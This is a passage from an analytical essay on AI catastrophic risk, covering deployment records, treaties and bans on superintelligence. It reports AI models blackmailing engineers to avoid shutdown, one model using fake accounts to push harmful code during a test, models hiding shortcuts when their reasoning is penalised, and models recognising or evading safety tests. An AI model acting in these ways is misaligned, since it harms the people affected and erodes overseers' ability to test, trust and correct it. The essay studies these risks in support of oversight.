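A success could also make the world harder to take over. Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the strength of everyone who might oppose it, so a model that could overpower humanity today might fail after aligned AIs had spent five years improving the world's defences. Carlsmith hopes for a future in which power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving. But later models would be stronger too, so the defences would have to keep up.

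Everything depends on one deployment only if failure is fatal and success protects people from later failures. Yudkowsky argues for the first condition, but he thinks the second holds only if somebody uses the successful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Without such an act, his argument implies a series of draws, each of which could be fatal.

### When damage adds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether a catastrophe needs any fatal deployment, and contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe this way, as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

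On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh's examples include disinformation, automated cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Society might survive each of these alone, but they can make each other worse. People who no longer trust their government or the news, for instance, may not cooperate in an emergency. The final shock could be fairly modest and needn't involve AI. The AI systems don't have to be misaligned either, since a disinformation tool can cause harm while doing exactly what its owner wants.

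The accumulative hypothesis is easy to confuse with the way cumulative risk grows over repeated draws. With repeated draws, each draw either causes a catastrophe or leaves the world as it was, so a thousand safe draws do no damage and don't make the next one more dangerous. On the accumulative hypothesis, every deployment may do a little harm, and these harms add up, leaving society less able to cope with each new shock.

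Suppose a series of independent draws carries a 1 per cent risk each year. After ten years the cumulative risk is 9.6 per cent, and if developers then stop, it rises no further. Now suppose that society faces one serious shock a year, and AI makes it less able to withstand each one. The first shock has a 1 per cent chance of causing collapse, the second 2 per cent, and so on up to 10 per cent in the tenth year. The cumulative risk is then about 43 per cent. If developers stop releasing models at that point but nobody repairs the damage, society still faces a 10 per cent risk every year.

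The numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how fast AI weakens society or how close it is to a critical threshold. Societies also recover from damage, so harm accumulates only if it arrives faster than people can repair it. If it does, the two kinds of risk can reinforce each other. An AI that would fail to overpower a healthy society might succeed against a weakened one, so an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without any developer building a more capable model.

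## What does surviving earlier deployments show about the next one?

Developers have released many AI models without causing a catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on how closely the next model resembles the earlier ones.

### What a safe record is worth

If all models carry the same unknown risk, safe deployments clearly lower the estimated risk of the next one. Starting from the earlier Beta(1, 99) curve, each safe draw adds one to the second number, so after 100 safe draws the curve is Beta(1, 199) and the estimate for the next model has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

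After n safe draws, the estimated risk on the next draw is 1/(100 + n). It falls to 0.1 per cent after 900 safe draws and to one in a million after 999,900. People who survive the first hundred draws still face a 33 per cent risk over the next hundred, compared with 50 per cent over the first. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, says companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. Companies could not realistically make enough safe releases to show from that record alone that they had met this standard.

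The size of the update also depends on how firmly someone held the first estimate. Beta(10, 990) has an average of 1 per cent too, but it describes someone much surer of that figure, and 100 safe draws lower it only to 0.91 per cent. For someone much less sure, with Beta(0.1, 9.9), which has the same average, 100 safe draws lower the estimate to 0.09 per cent, about a tenth of the first person's.

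Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes it unlikely that its current ones have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report gives other arguments for this conclusion and also lists reasons for doubt. A model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

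Even a modest chance of such a change can outweigh a good record. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the next model is like the last hundred, with a 0.5 per cent risk, and a 20 per cent chance that it is a new kind of system, with a 10 per cent risk, the overall risk is 2.4 per cent, which is higher than the estimate before the first release.

### Safe because they are weak

A model may have caused no catastrophe because its goals are good, or because it couldn't have caused one whatever its goals were. A hundred models too weak to cause a catastrophe would have a perfect record even if every one were badly misaligned, so their record would be no evidence of whether developers know how to align a stronger model.

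Models' limited capabilities may explain most of the record so far. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

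The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. An outside group with more access might have judged the safeguards stronger or weaker than these reviewers did.

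If the reviewers are right, the safe record depends on a limit that developers are working hard to remove. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more non-public data. It also found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

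People who think well of today's models often make the same distinction between current and future models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. His colleague Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

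### Safe because someone is watching

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during tests. METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

A disagreement over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard this question is to settle. Britain's AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful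 code.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same good scores, so another round of similar tests would not help much, but they predict very different behaviour in ordinary use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

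Training can also make bad behaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the notes the model writes as it reasons through a problem. Cheating-related language in those notes fell by 61 per cent. A developer who checked only the notes would have thought the penalty was working.

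In fact the model was probably cheating more. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's full safety report. Features of the model's answers that usually go with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent too, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

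This run shows fairly clearly that pressure on a model's written reasoning can make it mention its shortcuts less often, because in a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. The run was small and contributed to no released model, so it doesn't show that Google's products hide their cheating. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

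Developers may lose written reasoning as a source of evidence even if they never penalise it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A clean record from a model like these is weaker evidence than the same record from an older one, because monitors were less likely to catch a problem in its reasoning.

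### When a fatal draw leaves no witnesses

Anyone who looks back on a series of gambles with human extinction will find that humanity survived them all, whether the risk of each was one in a thousand or one in two. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because the way people gather evidence limits what they can observe. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

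Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied the idea to extinction in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). ("Anthropic" is a philosophical term here, unrelated to the company.) Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50 per cent chance of an asteroid impact that kills all observers nine times out of ten. On average, 500 planets are hit, and observers survive on 50 of them. That leaves observers on 550 planets, of which only 50, or 9 per cent, were hit. Survivors who estimated the risk by counting craters would put it at 9 per cent instead of 50.

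On the most pessimistic reading, survival is no evidence of safety, so a hundred safe deployments would leave the 1 per cent estimate unchanged.

A famous example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the opposite conclusion. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. He should conclude that they very probably meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed any other outcome. Teruji Thomas argues more generally in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates of risk from the historical record in the way earlier writers claimed.

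The firing squad seems the better comparison for AI, because the people asking about the next deployment were alive before the first one and could have said in advance what each theory of the risk predicted. Ten safe draws had a 90 per cent chance if the risk was 1 per cent per draw, and an 11 per cent chance if it was 20 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two theories equally likely should, after ten safe draws, be about 89 per cent confident in the lower risk. The philosophical puzzle is harder for asteroid impacts millions of years ago, because nobody was alive to make a prediction.

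Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used survival over a much longer period, the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, to estimate the natural risk of extinction. If that risk had been one in 87,000 a year, our species would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the risk was probably lower. They also examined whether selection effects could have badly distorted this estimate, and thought it unlikely. But the estimate covers only natural causes, so it can't tell us how risky a technology that is a few years old might be.

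Selection effects matter less for disasters short of extinction. An event that killed 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of such an event from the history of AI can be treated almost like ordinary evidence about the risk.

People cannot count failures that kill everyone. Airlines know roughly how often planes crash because investigators survive to study the wreckage. With extinction risk, people can count only successes and smaller accidents, and argue about how close those accidents came to something worse.

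### How lucky was the world in the Cold War?

Historians and political scientists have had this argument about nuclear war. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. During the crisis, the officer Vasili Arkhipov is said to have talked a Soviet submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues at the London institute Chatham House list 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, and conclude that individuals' judgement sometimes prevented nuclear weapons from being used.

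Bruno Tertrais disagrees. *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) reviews the known episodes and argues that the world was not as close to nuclear war as people often believe, because leaders were cautious and safeguards worked. For instance, we don't know what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported the alarm as a real attack. They might have waited for radar confirmation.

Survival alone doesn't decide between these views. If the risk of nuclear war was 1 per cent a year, the world had a 66 per cent chance of avoiding one between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. If the risk was 5 per cent a year, the chance was 12 per cent. The outcome favours the 1 per cent estimate by more than five to one, but someone with good independent reasons for the 5 per cent estimate could still reasonably say that we were lucky. Most people would probably have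 survived a nuclear war, at least at first, so selection effects don't weaken this evidence much.

Adding the near misses helps less than one might expect. If 13 crises in 40 years all ended safely, and we started with no idea how often such crises lead to war, a standard rule gives the next one a 1 in 15 chance of doing so, or a risk of about 2.2 per cent a year. If Tertrais is right that only three of the crises were serious, the same rule gives 1 in 5 for the next serious crisis, or about 1.5 per cent a year. A long list of near misses means that dangerous situations are common, but also that something has repeatedly kept them from leading to war.

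The 2026 incidents with AI models can be read in the same two ways. Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test could mean that dangerous tendencies are common, or that people catch them before they do serious harm. The optimistic reading depends on what stopped each incident from becoming worse. If it was the model's limited ability, as METR's October review suggests for the risk as a whole, that barrier will weaken as models improve. A better comparison with Petrov would be a case in which a capable model could have done enormous damage but a safeguard stopped it.

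### Do corrections carry over?

Developers can use the record of earlier deployments to find out what went wrong with one model and correct it in the next. This helps with later draws only if the correction also works in situations the developer didn't test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a problem seen in earlier models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 per cent to 15. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

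Training on scenarios so close to the test could suppress the behaviour that the test measured without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI in these conversations had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own, but the training produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the wider audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per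 cent.

Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later, was less encouraging. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found training that failed to carry over. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can't assume a correction has worked just because the model now passes the original test.

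Whether a fix works in a new situation is also a separate question from whether it works on a stronger model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence on the second question. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and a larger model is not necessarily capable of overpowering anybody.

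### Find the fault and train again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, proposes a plan for learning between draws. Developers train a model and examine it with many different tests, which might include inspecting its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training to an earlier point, change something and try again. Once the warning signs stop, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If they then find a serious warning sign, they go back to looking for the cause.

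The plan is meant for early AGI, at about the level of human experts. It doesn't assume that developers will understand why an attempt at alignment succeeds, and they would rely on trial and error. Anthropic had already done something similar on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly solved the problem by changing its training.

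The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an optimist quoted by Transformer, thinks alignment has turned out to be much easier than people feared because developers can survive many failures and learn from them. He argues that smooth progress and the cost of building a new model will prevent any single model from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If he is wrong about that, learning from failures still helps before the first critical try, but developers may be unable to correct a mistake they discover afterwards.

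The loop can produce a safe model only if its tests detect dangerous misalignment before the model does irreversible harm, and if existing training methods can produce an aligned model within a reasonable number of attempts. According to the essay, when it was written there had been essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That record is reassuring about the models of that time, but it would not include misalignment that nobody had detected.

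The essay accepts that the plan also depends on competition and regulation leaving developers enough time to finish. Each correction might mean discarding a large part of an expensive training run, and a company that fears its rivals may decide that an ambiguous warning isn't worth the delay.

### When correction selects for passing the tests

Repeating the loop gives misaligned models more chances to get through by luck. The next table shows the chance that at least one misaligned model passes every test, if each test catches 70 per cent of such models. In the last column, 5 per cent of misaligned models can recognise and pass all six tests.

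| Misaligned models tested | Two independent tests | Six independent tests | Six tests with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.07% | 5% |
| 5 | 38% | 0.4% | 23% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 7% | 99% |

The essay reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers, arguing that with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could be enough to let a dangerous model through, whereas with a full set of excellent tests developers might repeat the loop thousands of times. The last column shows how much this depends on the tests failing for different reasons. A model that can detect when people are testing it could defeat several apparently unrelated tests at once.

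A long run of failures is also evidence that the training method rarely produces aligned models. For example, a method might be equally likely to be good, producing an aligned model half the time, or bad, producing one only 1 per cent of the time. If the tests pass every aligned model and catch 95 per cent of misaligned ones, and the first model passes, there is a 13 per cent chance that it is misaligned. If five models fail before one passes, the chance that the passing model is misaligned is 66 per cent, and after ten failures it is 82 per cent. The chance rises, even though the tests are no less accurate, because each failure makes it more likely that the method is bad.

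The tests can also become less reliable if developers fix the symptom a test detects but not the underlying cause. In Google's run, the penalty reduced the number of shortcuts the model disclosed but not the number it took. The training scenarios closest to Anthropic's blackmail test had a milder version of the same problem. Developers therefore need tests that were not used to choose the correction, and the essay recommends adding new ones late in the process if many attempts have failed.

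It also recommends that researchers build misaligned models designed to evade the whole set of tests. If one gets through, the tests are inadequate. If none does, developers have learned only about the kinds of deception that those researchers could think of.

That limit becomes more serious as models improve. According to the essay, both of its main assumptions will probably start to fail once AI is far better than people at reasoning, because such a system might be harder to align and might evade tests in ways no human had considered. The essay's hope is that human-level AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. If the tests had wrongly passed those systems, developers would be relying on misaligned AI to judge whether the next model was safe.

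## What must be prevented if one draw can be fatal?

If one draw can be fatal and every capable model would share the flaw, building fewer capable models doesn't make people safer unless developers build none. People can then stay safe either by leaving the ball in the urn or by changing the world beforehand so that drawing it no longer leads to devastation.

### Bostrom's four routes

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing the motives of those who might misuse it, policing individuals so well that hardly anyone could carry out an act of mass destruction, and building global governance strong enough to hold states to their agreements. Restricting technology leaves the black ball in the urn, while the other three each remove one feature of the semi-anarchic default condition.

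Bostrom expects little from changing motives when anyone can use the technology. Halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because devastating civilization could take anywhere from one attacker to thousands. He is more hopeful about changing motives when the danger comes from a few states. A nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. AI is currently closer to this second case, since few companies and governments can train the strongest models. But the motives of the least cautious among them would have to change too, and they may create most of the risk.

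To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. Monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Policing AI could be much less intrusive. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the government can't control the ingredients, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. But training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could monitor data centres instead of people.

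Domestic policing doesn't help if governments themselves want to race. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make the solution "trivial", since it could forbid all states from using the technology destructively and send inspectors to check. In his nuclear example, a global institution might also keep some of the weapons to deter cheating. The equivalents for AI would be a treaty with inspections, or an international project with the sole right to build superintelligence.

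Bostrom thinks policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but misaligned AI may be an exception. A perfectly coordinated world with one careful AI project could still launch a misaligned system by mistake, which is the kind of disaster Bostrom attributes to bad luck. He adds in a note that leaders with strong surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to such foolish decisions. Good governance would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but they would still have to solve it.

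### Limits on some research but not all

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology. He defines technology so broadly that a halt would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. He also thinks a successful halt would be a disaster, because permanent stagnation would destroy most of humanity's potential even if no other dangers remained.

He does support limits on particularly dangerous lines of work. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. Laser enrichment might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it could also let people make bomb material with less energy and in smaller factories that are easier to hide.

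This applies differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order in which technologies arrive matters. Bostrom's protective examples include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes. For AI, funders could put less money into training stronger models and more into alignment research and computer security.

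The principle gives no lasting protection if defence is always harder than attack. It also requires people to know which technologies are dangerous before they develop them, and in AI the same work can both reduce danger and add to it. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer, but it also makes it more useful, which could attract money for building a stronger one.

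Bostrom also thinks countermeasures must be ready before the danger is obvious. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Countries sometimes act faster, and Bostrom credits the Montreal Protocol with successfully addressing damage to the ozone layer. But the time between a clear warning and a catastrophe could be hours or days. There may be no clear warning if people deny the danger, or if experts can't explain it without telling others how to cause it.

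A misaligned AI that waited until it could win might give no warning comparable to the first ruined cities in "easy nukes".

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give another reason to act early on AI. Until somebody trains a dangerous model, governments only need to control training. Afterwards, they would also have to control who runs the model and for what purpose, which would require more invasive measures. By then, chips would have spread more widely, and some governments might have built secret data centres.

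### What could reveal the colour of an AI ball?

Before a training run starts, regulators can know how much computation it will use. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scher and colleagues use computation as a proxy for what a model can do. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training.

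Using training compute as a proxy for danger can raise false alarms. One proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that, and none had caused a catastrophe. The limit is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model.

A limit on training computation can also give false reassurance. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach would take 10²² in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Some models also get better results by doing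 more computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training doesn't count.

Tests of capability measure the danger more directly, but they require a model to test, and by training one the developer has already taken a draw. Developers can test partly trained models and stop if the results are worrying, but this works only if dangerous abilities appear gradually and the tests detect them. A model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Users may also find new ways of prompting an old model that make it perform much better. Tests can also overstate ability, since agents that do well on benchmarks often need a lot of help with real work.

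Signs that AI is automating AI research might give an earlier warning. Scher and colleagues want to stop before this happens, because AI researchers could discover algorithms efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips. But companies see most of the evidence first, and it is hard to interpret. The October reports from OpenAI and Google seem to conflict, but both could be right if people are still needed for the slowest steps. Progress might then look steady until AI could do those steps too, and then accelerate quickly.

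METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, it may already be too late for a policy of stopping well before that point.

### Proposals to prohibit the draw

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute, a nonprofit, has collected 71,390 signatures. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The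 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The statement's prohibition covers only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the announcement that accompanied it, says AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. But the statement doesn't say at what point developers must stop, so a company could keep training stronger models and insist that the next one wouldn't be superintelligent.

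Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, try to fill this gap with a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence by its danger, as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's limits apply long before that point:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
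| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. Governments would begin enforcement with measures such as sanctions and could ultimately use cyberattacks or military strikes, even against countries that had not joined.

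They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. This could take decades. They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

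The treaty has to be more reliable than nuclear treaties have been. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. If one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that failed even once could be fatal.

### An agreement with a clock

Even if two countries sign such an agreement, each needs time to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, catching up takes 12 months instead of six, because the follower has fewer ideas left to copy as the gap closes.

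In the model, the countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Neither country's AI improves, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. If the follower started cheating after a year of pause, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years it could catch up in 5.7 months.

The leader then needs more intensive monitoring to discover a secret programme in time. If monitoring would expose such a programme *m* times a month on average, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. A country caught cheating also gets 1. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is just enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. But neither country will accept monitoring that lowers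 its payoff by more than 1.5, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, cooperation would remain worthwhile until at least month 31.8. If monitoring were twice as expensive, the agreement could never begin. If the follower verifiably committed to matching the leader's safety research, cooperation would be more valuable to both countries and would last until month 25.5. Agreement is harder between more equal rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast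 for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts. They also depend heavily on the assumed danger. If an open race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, as it does in Gan's simulation of AI development, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart and join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible at first, and the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, although in the simulation a leader that resumes work after a 36-month pause still finishes first.

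Gan's more general point is convincing. Two countries can keep the same gap in AI ability while each has less and less time to respond to cheating. In the model, this happens because computing power keeps growing, so the countries could keep that time from shrinking by freezing their total computing power. Scher and colleagues' treaty would track new chips and ban research into more efficient ones, but it would let factories keep making chips. They acknowledge that if the chips and factories were dismantled, a cheat could need a decade or more to rebuild.

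Deterrence is also a weak standard if one draw can be fatal. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Cutting its chance of success to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take about eight times as much monitoring and cost 6.7, more than four times what either country would pay.

### How long can a ban last?

A ban must last for as long as people know how to build superintelligence but not how to build it safely. If it has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it has an 18 per cent chance of failing within ten years and a 45 per cent chance within thirty. A failed ban would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because a secret project may be caught late or may not succeed. Still, a treaty meant to last decades would have to be extremely reliable.

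Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as chips. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, after four years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about nine days. Eventually home computers would be able to produce dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers. If research stopped, a limit on chips could work for much longer.

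Research may be the hardest part to police. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that a few hundred people are critical to their most advanced work, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Even an imperfectly enforced ban could be worthwhile if it gave alignment researchers more time. Bostrom says of dangerous technologies in general that it can help to "buy a little time" even if somebody is bound to develop them eventually.

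The ban could also last too long. Scientists may never broadly agree that superintelligence is safe while nobody is allowed to build it. The draft treaty calls for evidence that researchers could gather from weaker systems. That standard is more achievable, but the evidence might not apply to superintelligence. The United States and China would also both have to agree to relax any limits, so either could keep the ban in place after the other thought it unnecessary.

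### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom accepts that his remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could help a dictatorship survive forever or let an intolerant majority persecute anyone with unusual views. A world government could fall under the control of a terrible ideology, with no other country left to show a better way. Even a system built for emergencies and left switched off creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on.

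Bostrom replies that engineers could require several independent groups to approve each use of a surveillance system and hide any information that officials don't need. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic. These safeguards might work, but nobody has shown that they would survive a government determined to remove them. Bostrom argues only that the possibility of a black ball is an additional reason for surveillance, and doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

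Scher and colleagues' treaty requires far less surveillance than the Panopticon, since most people own nothing it would need to inspect. They also argue that power would be even more concentrated without the treaty, because if a company aligned a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is much weaker if superintelligence is decades away.

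They have a weaker answer to the danger of war. Their treaty would let one country attack another's data centres if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project, and that evidence could be wrong. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and a council would review the attack afterwards. But the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed, so it seems unlikely ever to rule against either of them.

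### The cost of a false alarm

If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a ban has a 90 per cent chance of holding back a technology that would not have killed everyone. People living under the ban might never find out whether it had saved them. Bostrom notes that delay is harmful if people are dying of causes that better technology could prevent, and in his later model of life expectancy, superintelligence would save them from most of those causes.

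Scher and colleagues reply that a ban would let people keep today's AI and develop specialised systems, and that no other industry would be allowed to run a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. Supporters can add that people could still build superintelligence later, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a strong argument on behalf of future generations, but a much weaker one for someone who is 70 today and would not live to see a ban lifted after thirty years. Such a person might reasonably accept a risk that would be indefensible for humanity as a whole.

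A ban might also deprive alignment researchers of help from more capable AI. Scher and colleagues think that the first systems able to help might not solve alignment quickly, and that building more capable ones would mean taking the risk the researchers were trying to avoid. These systems might also be misaligned, and researchers would then need a way to get useful work out of AI they couldn't trust.

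## How can risk be limited if the draws continue?

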